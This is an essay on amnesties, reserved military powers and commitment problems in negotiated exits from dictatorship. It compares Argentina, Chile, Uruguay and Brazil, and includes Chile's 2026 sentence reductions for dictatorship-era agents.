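# Amnesties and reserved military powers as the price of a negotiated exit from dictatorship

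## Why departing rulers ask for guarantees and why promises to them are hard to believe

An exit guarantee is a legal or practical promise that protects outgoing rulers or their institutions after they give up power. Dictators of several kinds have sought such promises. More than thirty countries moved from authoritarian to democratic government between 1974 and 1990, and Huntington found in *How Countries Democratize* (1991) that the military rulers among those leaving power almost always set the same two conditions. First, officers would not be prosecuted or otherwise punished for what they had done in power. Second, the armed forces would keep responsibility for national security, leadership of the ministries concerned with it, and often the arms factories and other businesses they already ran.

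Rulers and their opponents bargain over guarantees only when the regime can still hold on, though with difficulty, and the opposition lacks the means to remove it. Chile reached this deadlock in the mid-1980s. Protests put General Augusto Pinochet's government under heavy pressure from 1983, but by 1986 it was fairly clear that neither popular revolt nor guerrilla war would bring him down, according to Montes and Vial's *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile* (2005). Most opposition parties then decided to fight him under his own constitution, which provided for a plebiscite in 1988.

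A ruler in that position does not have to leave, but he may want to. Myanmar's generals faced no growing protest when they opened their political system in the 2010s. The political scientist James Fearon and the economist Patrick Francois, who model such exits in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (2026), think the generals wanted an end to sanctions, more investment and less dependence on China. The generals may also have feared that an uprising would one day sweep them and their families away.

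Regimes in this situation tend to divide into hard-liners, who believe authoritarian rule can and should continue, and soft-liners, who have concluded that it will soon need some form of electoral legitimacy. These terms come from Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, whose definition Biekart quotes in *Guillermo O’Donnell’s ‘Thoughtful Wishing’ about Democracy and Regime Change* (2015). Soft-liners do the negotiating, and Mainwaring notes in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation* (1989) that they use the danger of a hard-line coup to strengthen their bargaining position.

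What they ask for usually takes one or more of four forms:

- An amnesty bars prosecution for crimes committed under the regime. If the regime enacts it for its own members or agents, it is a self-amnesty.
- Appointed seats put legislators whom no voter chose into parliament. Chile's 1980 constitution added nine appointed senators to 26 elected ones.
- A budget floor sets a minimum of military spending that elected politicians may not cut.
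- Command autonomy leaves the armed forces to run themselves, above all in the choice and removal of commanders. After 1989 a Chilean president could dismiss the head of one service only if the head of another voted for it.

An amnesty protects people, while the other three protect an institution. Those three are examples of a reserved domain, an area of policy or an institution that elected governments may not control. In Chile, reserved domains are usually called "authoritarian enclaves". The two kinds of protection depend on each other. Legislators can repeal an amnesty if they have the votes, so a general who fears trial has good reason to care who sits in the senate.

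### The commitment problem

A party has a commitment problem when it cannot make others believe its promise, because it will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop it. Promises to a departing dictatorship are hard to believe because the rulers must give up power before they can see whether the promises are kept.

A promise of immunity looks credible when the deal is made. The army controls the government and will stay in power if the talks fail. The opposition wants to govern, so it has good reason to offer immunity, and its leaders may well mean it.

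Once the soldiers return to barracks, their threat is a coup, which is harder than staying in power because officers have to organise without control of the state. It also gets harder with time. Fearon and Francois point out that civilian ministers learn to organise resistance, reform the forces and promote officers with fewer ties to the old regime, and that the public may come to regard a return to dictatorship as unacceptable. These changes are gradual, however, and Huntington stresses that soldiers who withdrew easily could also come back easily, and that every democracy that followed a military regime began under the threat of a second coup.

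The new government's reasons for breaking the promise do not fade in the same way. A trial of the generals may be popular, and money the army gives up can pay for schools. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, add that democracy brings people into office who took no part in the pact. A party leader who made the deal with the generals might feel some obligation to them, or at least some embarrassment about breaking it, but a deputy who enters parliament eight years later has no such feelings.

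Everyone in the negotiations can foresee all this, so the ruler discounts the promise before he signs. Albertus and Menaldo use this reasoning to explain why Muammar Gaddafi of Libya refused offers of asylum in 2011 and fought on until his own people killed him. The refusal proved disastrous for him and for the many thousands who died in the war, but Albertus and Menaldo do not think it was irrational, because he had no means of holding anyone to the offer.

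Fearon and Francois put the argument into a small model. In each period the state yields a fixed sum, set at 1, which whoever governs can divide. A regime that stays in power survives each period with probability S. If δ is the weight that it gives to the next period's income relative to this one's, staying is worth

V = S / (1 − δS).

Suppose the army hands over power instead. It can try to retake power, but a coup now succeeds only with probability pS, where p is less than 1, so the option of a coup is worth pV. The elected government can work out this figure as well as the generals can, and it offers them just enough to deter a coup. The generals therefore get only pV by leaving, which is less than V, the value of staying, so they never leave. If S and δ are both 0.9 and p is 0.8, for example, staying is worth about 4.7 and leaving about 3.8.

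Any p below 1 produces this result, so even a small loss of strength is enough. It holds even though a peaceful handover leaves more to divide. In the model, a revolution destroys part of what the state yields, so with these values the total is 10 after a peaceful handover, against less than 10 under continued dictatorship. Some split of that 10 would suit both sides, but the opposition cannot bind itself to it.

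An older strand of theory concerns doubts about the rulers' promises rather than the opposition's. In the work of Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, as Fearon and Francois summarise it, rulers promise protesters a share of the country's wealth. The protesters know the rulers will break that promise once the protest is over, so the rulers concede elections, which are harder to take back. Both problems can exist in the same country, but doubt about the rulers' promises makes democracy attractive to a frightened elite as a way to prevent a revolt, whereas doubt about the opposition's promises makes the same elite try to stay in power.

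Sutter (1995), in *Settling Old Scores*, saw the coup threat as more effective. He agreed that political deals are not enforceable contracts and that punishing former rulers undoes the pact that got them out. But an army can still step back into politics after it has left, and Sutter argued that it can use this power to hold the other side to its word. In his model, as Fearon and Francois describe it, the new leaders either keep the deal or break it altogether, and the threat of a coup is credible against an outright breach. Fearon and Francois disagree because they believe that a government can break the deal a little at a time, stopping each time just short of the point at which the army would act.

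Their evidence comes from Myanmar, where the constitution written by the military barred the opposition leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, from the presidency. After her party won the 2015 election, it created a new post for her, State Counsellor, ranking above the president. The generals signaled in January 2016 that a coup was possible, then tolerated the change. This is only one episode, though a telling one, because the breach was significant and the army was strong. The military staged a coup five years later, in February 2021, but Fearon and Francois think it implausible that overreach by the elected government caused it.

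Albertus and Menaldo think a constitution that the old regime writes before it leaves can make promises to departing rulers easier to believe. Fearon and Francois look instead to revenues and offices that the army continues to control directly.

### How much trust a ruler needs

A calculation with invented numbers shows how demanding the ruler's position is. Suppose that staying in power is worth 10 to him if he survives and −20 if his enemies overthrow him, and that he puts his chance of survival at 0.7. Staying is then worth

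0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.

Leaving gives the ruler a quiet retirement with less money and power, worth 4, if the new government keeps its promise. If the government breaks its promise, leaving is worth −20, the same as an overthrow. If q is the probability that the government keeps its promise, leaving is worth 4q − 20(1 − q), or 24q − 20. This exceeds 1, the value of staying, only when q is above 21/24, or 0.875. A ruler who thinks the promise has an 80 percent chance of holding therefore stays, even though staying carries a three in ten chance of ruin.

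Now suppose that a broken promise leaves him with only −8, while an overthrow still leaves him with −20. Leaving is worth 12q − 8, and the threshold falls to 9/12, or 0.75. It falls because the ruler loses less if the promise is broken, even though the new government is no more trustworthy. Exile in a safe country is the obvious way to limit his loss. Sutter thought that asylum could ease the problem, but that the host country may also have an incentive to break its promise.

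The ruler's grip on power matters as much as the promise. If he puts his chance of survival at 0.8, staying is worth 4, the same as leaving under a promise that is kept, so no guarantee of this kind will persuade him to leave. If the chance falls to 0.4, staying is worth −8, and with the original −20 for a broken promise he will leave if q is above 0.5. Guarantees can therefore change his decision in a middle range, where he is neither secure nor desperate.

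Albertus and Menaldo looked at the last dictator before each of 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004, and found that 19 of them, or 17 percent, suffered exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office. A ruler judging by this record would put his chance of safety at about 83 percent. In the invented example, that is too low for the exit where failure has a payoff of −20 but high enough for the one where the payoff is −8. The record is a weak guide, though, because it mixes rulers who had secured protection with rulers who had not, and it stops after a year. It also presumably underrepresents the rulers with most to fear from leaving, since they were the most likely to stay.

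### Four handovers in South America

Four military regimes in South America gave up power within seven years of one another, with very different bargaining strength. The years and the rulers' fates below come from Albertus and Menaldo, and the account of who drove each change comes from Huntington.

| Year | Country | Last military ruler | Who drove the change | Ruler's fate within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
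| 1983 | Argentina | Reynaldo Bignone | Regime collapsed after defeat in war | Prison |
| 1985 | Uruguay | Gregorio Álvarez | Regime and opposition together | Unpunished |
| 1985 | Brazil | João Figueiredo | Regime | Unpunished |
| 1990 | Chile | Augusto Pinochet | Regime | Unpunished |

Brazil's generals dominated their own departure, and Huntington thinks civilian politicians had little choice but to accept their terms. He notes that some scholars believe the government lost control of the transition to strikes and popular mobilisation in 1979 and 1980, while others reply that it was still strong enough in the mid-1980s to resist demands for a direct presidential election. In Uruguay the two sides were more evenly matched, and the military had to modify some of its demands.

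Chile's guarantees predated the negotiation. Pinochet's government had written them into the 1980 constitution, when it had no serious opposition and expected to rule for many more years. Montes and Vial report that Pinochet and his advisers never believed they would lose the plebiscite of October 1988. They lost by 55 percent to 43, which led to elections in December 1989 and a civilian government in March 1990. In the months between, the opposition bargained over amendments to the constitution already in force, but it could not get rid of the appointed senators. González reported in *CHILE* (2005) that Pinochet stayed on as head of the army until March 1998.

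Argentina's military asked for the same assurances as the others, but it had lost the 1982 war with Britain over the Falkland Islands (Malvinas), and civilian leaders flatly rejected its requests. Huntington describes the outcome as a virtually unconditional surrender. A departing army's bargaining strength comes mainly from its ability to stay in power, and secondly from its ability to return, and defeat weakened both. A regime with a poor chance of surviving will accept a weak promise, like the ruler in the example whose threshold dropped to 0.5, and an opposition that does not much fear a coup has little reason to promise anything. Greece's military rulers, whose regime also collapsed after a military defeat, met with the same refusal.

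Even so, the Argentine military gave up less than it seemed to at the time. Mainwaring judged in 1989 that the armed forces had protected some of their interests in 1982 and after, and that the scale of their failure had hidden this until they began to reassert themselves in politics.

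## Self-amnesties, negotiated amnesties and pardons, and how they came undone

An amnesty usually defines the acts it covers by date and type of offence, without naming anyone, and a judge who finds that a case fits must close it. A self-amnesty, which a regime enacts for its own side, is a weak guarantee from the start because the people who will govern next have promised nothing.

A reciprocal amnesty covers the regime's opponents as well as its agents. Brazil's 1979 law is the usual example, though critics deny that the exchange was fair. A reciprocal amnesty can also be a self-amnesty, because "reciprocal" describes who benefits, while "self-amnesty" describes who makes the law and for whose sake. A dictatorship that includes its opponents can later defend the amnesty as mutual, and it gives up little if it has already killed, jailed or exiled most of them.

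An elected parliament can also pass an amnesty. It may do so freely, because officers threaten to disobey the courts, or to honour a bargain with the departing rulers. An amnesty passed to honour such a bargain is a negotiated one.

A pardon lifts the punishment of named people without undoing the verdict, and a president normally grants it after conviction. A sentence reduction works the same way but only shortens the punishment. A limitation period is a general deadline for prosecution, so it protects anyone who avoids prosecution until it passes. Lawmakers can use such deadlines as a form of amnesty. Peru's Congress passed one law that applied limitation periods to crimes against humanity and another that amnestied soldiers. According to La República's *Caso Cayara* (2026), the Supreme Court refused to apply either law when it upheld the convictions of soldiers for killings at Cayara in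 1988.

An amnesty is harder to undo than most laws. Under a rule common in Latin American criminal law, a defendant is entitled to the most lenient law in force at any time between the act and the judgment, so people covered by an amnesty can still invoke it after a congress repeals it. Prosecutors therefore have to persuade judges that the amnesty was never valid, that it did not cover the acts in question, or that some higher rule overrides it.

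### Argentina

Argentina's military government issued Law 22.924, called the Law of National Pacification, on 22 September 1983, five weeks before the election that ended its rule. The law granted amnesty for offences with a "terrorist or subversive" purpose committed between 25 May 1973 and 17 June 1982, and for anything done to prevent or suppress them. It nominally applied to both sides, but it excluded members of armed groups who were not living openly and legally in Argentina, and many of the surviving guerrillas were abroad or in hiding.

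Civilian leaders had already refused the army's requests for assurances, so no party had bound itself to respect the amnesty. Ítalo Luder, the Peronist candidate for president, thought repeal would come too late to matter, because defendants could still invoke the amnesty as the more lenient law. Raúl Alfonsín of the Radical Party promised to void the amnesty and won the election. In December 1983 the new Congress passed Law 23.040, which repealed the amnesty and declared it incurably void. A void law never had any effect, so defendants could not invoke it.

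Alfonsín ordered the prosecution of nine former junta members and of guerrilla leaders. The armed forces' high court made little progress, and a civilian court in Buenos Aires took over the junta case. In December 1985 it sentenced General Jorge Videla and Admiral Emilio Massera to life in prison, gave three other commanders shorter terms and acquitted four. The judges also called for investigation of the officers who had carried out the commanders' orders.

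That call worried far more officers than the trial itself, and Alfonsín tried to limit the damage. The Full Stop Law of December 1986 gave the courts 60 days to summon suspects, after which the remaining cases would lapse. Judges gave up their summer recess and summoned several hundred officers before the deadline. In April 1987 soldiers under Lieutenant Colonel Aldo Rico mutinied and occupied the infantry school outside Buenos Aires. In June Congress passed the Due Obedience Law, which required courts to presume that most officers below colonel had followed orders they could not question and barred prosecutors from offering evidence to the contrary.

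An elected congress passed these laws and the Supreme Court upheld the second within weeks, so they were not self-amnesties. They were not part of an exit deal either, because the army had left power with almost nothing and won this protection more than three years later, through a mutiny that stopped well short of a coup. Sutter argues that an army's ability to return gives it power over elected governments. That fits this episode, although the soldiers used that power to get a new promise rather than to defend an old one.

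Alfonsín's successor, Carlos Menem, completed the retreat from prosecution with pardons. In October 1989 he pardoned more than 200 people, many of whom had not yet stood trial, although pardons usually follow conviction. In December 1990 he freed Videla, Massera and the other imprisoned commanders, and the guerrilla leader Mario Firmenich.

The amnesties began to unravel because the Due Obedience Law did not cover the theft of children. In 1998 a judge had Videla arrested for that crime. The same exception led to the case against Julio Simón, a policeman who had taken part in the 1978 abduction of José Poblete, Gertrudis Hlaczik and their baby daughter. A court could try him for taking the child but not for the torture and disappearance of her parents. Judge Gabriel Cavallo found this contradiction indefensible and in March 2001 ruled the Full Stop and Due Obedience laws unconstitutional.

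Congress had repealed both laws in 1998, but only for the future, so the repeal reopened no cases. In 2003, with President Néstor Kirchner's support, Congress returned to its 1983 method and declared the laws void. The Supreme Court agreed in the Simón ruling of June 2005, by seven votes to one. The majority relied heavily on the Inter-American Court's case law. Carlos Fayt, the dissenter, held that the constitution's ban on retroactive punishment took precedence over any treaty. In 2007 the court also struck down Menem's pardon of General Santiago Riveros, which opened the way to undoing his other pardons.

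In May 2017 Argentina's Supreme Court applied the rule that defendants benefit from the more lenient law in a different way. By three votes to two, it allowed a convicted torturer, Luis Muiña, to count part of his pre-trial detention double under a law that Congress had repealed in 2001. Within a week, after mass protests, Congress barred the benefit for crimes against humanity, and the court changed its position the following year.

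### Chile

Pinochet's junta issued Decree-Law 2191 in April 1978, twelve years before it gave up power. Like the 1980 constitution, the decree became an exit guarantee later, when it stayed in force after Pinochet left office. It covered crimes committed between 11 September 1973, the day of the coup, and 10 March 1978. It also covered people whom military courts had already convicted, which helped some left-wing prisoners. The junta excluded the murder of Orlando Letelier, a former minister whom its agents had killed in Washington, because the United States was pressing for justice. Despite the clause for prisoners, the decree was a self-amnesty, because the junta made it without bargaining with anyone and the main beneficiaries were its own agents, almost none of whom had faced trial.

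The Supreme Court upheld the amnesty decree in 1990. President Patricio Aylwin could not repeal it, because the appointed senators left his coalition short of a majority in the upper house. In 1991 he made the narrower argument to the court that the amnesty applied only to certain acts between certain dates, so a judge had to establish what had happened, when, and who had done it before deciding whether it covered a case. Some judges investigated on that basis, but higher courts mostly kept closing the cases.

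Judges eventually found a way around the decree through the doctrine of continuing crimes, which are offences that go on over a period of time. Kidnapping is the standard example, because it lasts from the seizure until the victim goes free or dies. If soldiers seized a man in October 1973 and nobody has ever found him or proved his death, the kidnapping was legally still in progress on 11 March 1978, the day after the amnesty's period closed, so the amnesty does not cover it. The limitation period has not begun either, because it starts only when the crime ends.

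Defence lawyers called this a fiction, and they had a point, since hardly anyone believed that the victims were still alive in secret cells. Under the doctrine, a soldier who revealed where a body lay could also end the case against the killers, because the ongoing kidnapping would become a murder committed in 1973, which the amnesty covered. Families who had recovered a body therefore had a weaker case than those still searching.

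The Supreme Court accepted the doctrine in July 1999, in Judge Juan Guzmán's case against officers of the "Caravan of Death", a military squad that flew from town to town in October 1973 having prisoners killed. The change had begun before Pinochet's arrest in London in October 1998, though the arrest surely emboldened Chilean judges. In September 1998 the court had reopened the case of Pedro Poblete Córdova's disappearance, ruling that the Geneva Conventions applied. In 2004 it upheld a prison sentence for Manuel Contreras, who had run DINA, Pinochet's first secret police, for the disappearance of Miguel Ángel Sandoval.

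In December 2006 the court ruled on the murders too, in the case of two men shot at Molco, in southern Chile, in 1973, whose deaths were not in doubt. It held that the killings were crimes against humanity, which neither an amnesty nor a limitation period can cover. From then on it made no difference whether a body had been found. Sentences were often light, however, because from 2007 the court frequently treated the years that had passed as a mitigating factor, and many convicted men never went to prison.

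Congress has never repealed Decree-Law 2191, but it goes unused. This cautious route had an advantage over Argentina's because Chilean judges did not have to wait for a majority in a senate that Pinochet had designed.

### Uruguay

In August 1984, at the Naval Club in Montevideo, Uruguay's commanders agreed with three parties on terms for an election: the Colorados, the left-wing Frente Amplio (Broad Front) and the small Civic Union. The National Party stayed away because the regime was holding its leader, Wilson Ferreira, in prison. The commanders put the terms of the Naval Club Pact into Institutional Act No. 19, which confirmed the November vote and gave the armed forces some temporary powers but contained nothing about prosecution.

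Whether the negotiators made an unwritten agreement on impunity is still disputed. The Frente Amplio has always denied it. Julio María Sanguinetti, who negotiated for the Colorados and won the presidency, also said that the talks had not settled the matter. He argued instead that the military should have an equivalent of the amnesty that parliament gave political prisoners in March 1985, which excluded soldiers and policemen.

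The main evidence for a tacit deal is the law that eventually protected the officers. Courts had begun to summon them in 1986, and General Hugo Medina, the army commander who had led the military side at the Naval Club, locked the summonses in a safe. On 22 December 1986, with the first hearings due, parliament passed Law 15.848, the Expiry Law. Its first article attributes the end of the state's claim to punish to the "logic of the events" set in motion by the 1984 agreement. But the National Party had a large part in that wording and had reason to blame the parties that had gone to the Naval Club without it, so the article is better evidence that the party alleged a deal than that one existed. An explicit promise looks unlikely, since nobody has produced one in four decades. But officers who heard no demand for trials during the talks could easily have taken this as an assurance.

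The Expiry Law is best described as an amnesty that parliament granted under threat of military disobedience, though its link to an earlier negotiation is disputed. It is hard to classify among the usual types. It was not a self-amnesty, because an elected parliament passed it, nor was it reciprocal, because it protected only the state's agents. Its drafters also avoided the word "amnesty".

One clause also made the law fragile. It required a judge who received a complaint to ask the executive whether the law covered the case, and the executive had 30 days to answer. For almost twenty years presidents routinely answered yes, but in 2005 Tabaré Vázquez, the first president from the Frente Amplio, began to answer no. His government held that the law did not cover civilians, senior commanders, or crimes committed abroad in cooperation with other dictatorships. In October 2009 a court sentenced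 General Gregorio Álvarez, the last military president, to 25 years for 37 killings.

Voters had meanwhile kept the law twice. About 56 percent chose to keep it in an April 1989 referendum, when many feared a clash with the army. In October 2009 about 48 percent voted for a constitutional amendment to annul it, just short of the majority it needed. Six days before that vote, the Supreme Court had ruled the law unconstitutional in the case of Nibia Sabalsagaray, a young communist who died in an army barracks in 1974. In Uruguay such a ruling binds only the case at hand, so each family had to win the same argument in its own case.

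In February 2011 the Inter-American Court, in *Gelman v. Uruguay*, ordered the state to ensure that the Expiry Law no longer obstructed investigations, regardless of what voters had decided. A bill to annul the Expiry Law's effects failed in May on a tied vote in the lower house, after a deputy from the governing party declined to support it. President José Mujica then revoked the executive decisions that had closed cases. In October, days before many lawyers expected the limitation period to run out, parliament passed Law 18.831. It restored the state's power to punish the offences, excluded the years since 1986 from the limitation period, and classed the offences as crimes against humanity.

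In February 2013, Uruguay's Supreme Court struck down, by four votes to one, two main provisions of the 2011 law that had reopened prosecutions for dictatorship-era crimes. The majority accepted that parliament could restore prosecution, but not that it could lengthen a limitation period or reclassify offences after the fact, because the constitution bars retroactive criminal laws that harm the defendant. Argentina had faced the same legal problem and reached the opposite answer. A few days before the ruling, the court had moved Mariana Mota, a judge with dozens of dictatorship cases, to a civil court, and protesters occupied the Supreme Court building.

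Prosecutions continued, but more slowly. Many judges have reasoned that the limitation period could not run while the Expiry Law kept prosecutors out of court. This gives the same result as the 2011 law without relying on it. A specialised prosecutor took over the cases in 2018. The political reaction came with Cabildo Abierto, a party that Guido Manini Ríos founded after losing his post as army commander in 2019. The party joined the next governing coalition and in 2020 proposed restoring the Expiry Law, but its larger partners would not support the proposal. It also campaigned for home detention for elderly prisoners.

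### Chile's sentence reductions of 2026

The dispute in Chile also centres on elderly prisoners, and a change of government there has partly restored impunity. José Antonio Kast, who took office on 11 March 2026, is the first president to have voted for Pinochet in the 1988 plebiscite, according to El País' *Los planes de Kast para Punta Peuco* (2026). Until November 2025, the state reserved Punta Peuco prison for former soldiers, policemen and agents. In February 2026 it held 148 men, most of them in their eighties. Kast promised to consider pardons case by case. He later said that he had pardoned nobody, according to Meganoticias' *Estamos ordenándolo* (2026), but his government used a less visible route.

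Under Law 19.856 of 2003, Chilean prisoners can shorten their sentences through good conduct, and the justice ministry signs a decree for each reduction. The law does not list crimes against humanity among the excluded crimes. El Mostrador's *Caso Pedófilos* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the news outlet Reportea, reports that Sebastián Piñera's ministry relied on that omission in 2020 and 2021 to cut at least 19 sentences for dictatorship-era crimes without any court order. Relatives of the disappeared sued, and in April 2023 the Supreme Court agreed with them that the ministry had to apply the conditions of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, which include remorse and effective cooperation with investigators. The reductions had already taken effect by then, although three of the freed men returned to prison after convictions for other crimes.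 It also reports that Gabriel Boric's government refused such requests, and that from 2022 to 2026 the Supreme Court rejected 20 of them and granted four.

Kast's ministry began to file reports in support of the prisoners in late April 2026. In May it cut three sentences by decree, again without a ruling that required it to:

- César Acuña, an agent of the CNI, the secret police that replaced DINA, got 19 months off a sentence of ten years and a day for the kidnapping of five members of an armed left-wing group in 1987. Nobody has found the five.
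- Miguel Arias, a former policeman, got nine months off his sentence for the kidnapping of Justo Flores, an 18-year-old worker, in October 1973.
- Manuel Cabezas, a former air force sergeant, got eight months off his sentence for torturing a student and a worker in 1973.

The sentence reductions were short, but each was enough to free its recipient. Arias and Cabezas committed their crimes during the period the 1978 amnesty covers, so the state could punish them only because judges had stopped applying it. Cabezas denied the crimes and said he had earned the reduction through outstanding conduct, according to El Mostrador's *Condenado por torturas agradece a Kast rebaja de pena* (2026). That denial would have counted against him under the Supreme Court's test of remorse.

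The ministry also stopped opposing former agents' requests in court for release or shorter sentences. Since 2017 its Human Rights Programme had attended every hearing on such requests. Four civil society groups told the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights that between March and October 2026 the programme had stayed away or withdrawn 29 times, in cases involving 24 agents. They say this led to six immediate releases and two shorter sentences, according to El Mostrador's *Rebajas de condenas ahora llegaron a la Comisión Interamericana* (2026). One of the groups, a network of lawyers and observers, described the practice to the news agency EFE as a "passive pardon" and named five freed men. Two of them had helped to dig up and burn the bodies of murdered farm workers in 1979 to hide the evidence, according to ABC Color's *Denuncian la liberación de cinco exagentes de Pinochet* (2026).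 The government's human rights office replied that it analyses each case thoroughly before deciding whether to intervene.

Judges have mostly refused such requests when the decision was theirs. In November 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a bid for early parole by Nelson Medina, who is serving 20 years for a 1986 attack in which soldiers set two young demonstrators on fire, killing one. The Santiago Court of Appeals turned down Patricio González and two other former servicemen, although the deputy justice minister had supported the requests of González and one of the others, according to El Mostrador's *Suprema rechaza amparo que buscaba beneficios para exmilitar* (2026). González stayed in prison for the same kidnappings as Acuña, whom the ministry freed by decree.

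Relatives of Acuña's victims challenged his release with an *amparo*, an emergency petition that protects personal liberty and security. The Santiago court declared it inadmissible because the release threatened neither. Meganoticias' *Suprema confirma que no revisará vía amparo la rebaja* (2026) reports that a majority of the Supreme Court agreed. Neither court decided whether the decree was lawful, and the families' lawyers announced a slower constitutional action.

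The reductions might have drawn less attention if the ministry had not also shortened the sentences of some fifty people convicted of sexual crimes against children. After that came out in late October, the deputy justice minister lost his post. On 9 November the government suspended all sentence reductions, according to The Rio Times' *Chile Minister Denies 24-Hour Court Deadline* (2026). Opposition deputies tried to impeach the justice minister, Fernando Rabat. The motion received 75 votes on 30 November, two short of the 77 needed, with 69 against and nine abstentions, according to CNN Chile's *Cámara rechaza acusación constitucional contra Fernando Rabat* (2026). Rabat's lawyer argued that a minister does not break the constitution by applying a plausible reading of the law in good faith. He added that 75 percent of the Supreme Court's interventions had supported the minister, according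 to El Dínamo's *Cámara de Diputados rechaza acusación constitucional contra ministro Rabat* (2026). That is nearly the reverse of Reportea's count for dictatorship-era prisoners, so his figure presumably includes other kinds of crime.

The dispute was still open in early December 2026. A bill to ban sentence reductions was waiting in the Senate's constitution committee, and Kast accused the committee of obstructing it, according to Puranoticia's *Presidente Kast acusa "obstrucción política" en el Senado*. El Mostrador's *Oposición reúne 62 firmas para investigar rebajas de penas* (2026) reports that on 3 December opposition deputies submitted 62 signatures for a committee of inquiry into all the reductions since March, a request that the full Chamber of Deputies must approve. In March the Senate had voted 23 to 22 to pass another bill, which would let some prisoners serve their sentences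 outside prison, and sent it to the Chamber. Kast defended it as a different way of serving a sentence and denied that it was a pardon, according to El Dínamo's *Kast se suma al debate por proyecto de conmutación de penas* (2026).

None of this revives the amnesty of 1978, because the convictions stand and the courts can still hand down new ones. The known releases are few relative to the prison's population, but there may be more, because Reportea found no complete public register of sentence reductions. The share of a sentence that a convicted man serves has changed, and a minister can change it again without a vote in Congress.

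The table leaves these reductions out and gives the time from each measure's adoption to the decisions that broke it.

| Measure | Who made it, and when | How it failed | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, Decree-Law 2191 | Military junta, 1978 | Judges stopped applying it, with no repeal | 20 years to the first breach, 28 until it no longer covered killings |
| Argentina, Law 22.924 | Military government, 1983 | New Congress declared it void | 3 months |
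| Argentina, Full Stop and Due Obedience laws | Elected congress, 1986 and 1987 | Congress declared them void in 2003 and the Supreme Court agreed in 2005 | About 18 years |
| Argentina, Menem's pardons | Elected president, 1989 and 1990 | Supreme Court struck one down in 2007 | About 17 years |
| Uruguay, Expiry Law | Elected parliament, 1986 | Executive excluded cases from 2005, and parliament restored prosecution in 2011 | 19 years to the first exclusions, 25 to the new law |

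## Brazil's 1979 amnesty and why it has survived

Brazil's amnesty has outlasted those of its neighbours. General João Figueiredo, the last military president, signed Law 6.683 on 28 August 1979, more than five years before he left office. Federal prosecutors have yet to secure a lasting conviction against any agent of the dictatorship.

### What Law 6.683 covers

*Lei nº 6.683, de 28 de agosto de 1979* (Câmara dos Deputados, 1979) grants amnesty for political crimes, and for crimes "connected" with them, committed between 2 September 1961 and 15 August 1979. It also benefits people who had lost their political rights, and public servants, soldiers and union leaders whom the regime had punished under its emergency decrees. Later articles add students, workers dismissed for striking, and exiles who had missed military service. Political prisoners went free and exiles came home. Brasil de Fato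 traces the pressure for amnesty to 1975, when Therezinha Zerbini's Women's Movement for Amnesty began a campaign that gathered 16,000 signatures. Campaigners also wanted the regime's agents to answer for their crimes.

The amnesty excluded anyone already convicted of terrorism, robbery, kidnapping or attacks on people. A guerrilla awaiting trial for a bank robbery therefore benefited, but a comrade with a final sentence for the same robbery did not. Most of those excluded were free within about a year because a milder national security law had cut their sentences. Soldiers and officials the regime had expelled could return only if a post was vacant and the administration wanted them, and they got no back pay. Low-ranking soldiers from left-wing and nationalist movements gained nothing until years later, according to an interview in Brasil de Fato.

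The amnesty's definition of connected crimes protects torturers, although no clause mentions them. It covers crimes "of any nature" that relate to political crimes or have a political motive. Criminal lawyers normally call two crimes connected when the same people commit them for a common purpose, or when one serves to carry out or hide the other. By that definition, a guerrilla who forges a passport to escape after a robbery commits a connected crime, but a policeman who tortures him does not, because the policeman is acting against the offender and has no part in the offence. However, the words "of any nature" and "relate to" are loose enough to cover a policeman who tortures a prisoner to learn about her organisation, and judges accepted this looser reading.

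### The Supreme Court's three premises

The Brazilian Bar Association challenged that reading in 2008 through ADPF 153, an action that allows the Supreme Court to test laws older than the 1988 constitution. It argued that a Congress with appointed senators had passed a self-amnesty, and that neither survivors nor the families of the dead had taken part in the supposed agreement. On 29 April 2010 the court rejected the challenge by seven votes to two. Justice Eros Grau, whom the regime had arrested and tortured, wrote the leading opinion. The court's president, Cezar Peluso, said that Brazil had chosen "the path of concord", according to O Povo's *Lei da Anistia* (2026).

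The ruling rests on three premises, according to its official summary, which Justice Flávio Dino reproduces in a later vote in *Recurso Extraordinário com Agravo 1.501.674 Pará*. The first is that the amnesty was bilateral. The majority accepted that the word "connected" had a special meaning specific to the transition, under which the law forgave the state's agents as well as its opponents. The Bar Association had made this reading easier to accept by writing in its petition that the drafters had "sought" to include the agents, and the court used that word against it.

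Whether the opposition agreed to this depends on how freely Congress could bargain in 1979. Congress could not propose an amnesty itself. When a deputy, Laerte Vieira, tried in 1978, the National Security Council's secretariat replied that the constitution reserved such bills for the president, and that an amnesty should wait for wider reforms with "the necessary safeguards", according to a document in Fundação Ulysses Guimarães' *Relatorios de Projetos de Lei da Anistia* (2022), a collection of the regime's papers. In the early hours of 22 August 1979, the day of the vote, 800 plain-clothes soldiers occupied the public galleries, although campaigners got in that afternoon. Newspapers had reported an order from the presidential palace to pass the government's text unchanged, according to *As disputas pela interpretação da lei de anistia de 1979*.

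Still, the vote was not a formality. A broader version lost by only 206 to 201 in the lower house, where voters had elected every member, so the appointed senators did not decide the result. Pressure alone does not set Brazil's law apart from other exit guarantees either, since a regime can extract a guarantee only because it could otherwise stay in power. It is less clear what the opposition agreed to. In a thesis on the slogan "broad, general and unrestricted amnesty", Silva Neto (2025) found that campaigners and the armed forces attached different meanings to it. The court described the amnesty as broad and general. Justice Ayres Britto, one of the two dissenters, objected that the drafters had not dared to state openly that they were pardoning torturers. Because one side never stated the pact's central term, the pact is hard to enforce against the victims, who took no part in negotiating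 it.

Grau's second premise was that the amnesty was a "measure-law", a term from German legal theory for a statute that settles a particular matter at once, as an administrative order does, and sets no rule for the future. He reasoned that judges may adapt ordinary laws to changing values but must read a measure-law as people understood it when Congress passed it. He also reasoned that the amnesty had taken full effect in 1979, so the United Nations convention against torture, in force since 1987, and the 1988 constitution's ban on amnesties for torture came too late to affect it.

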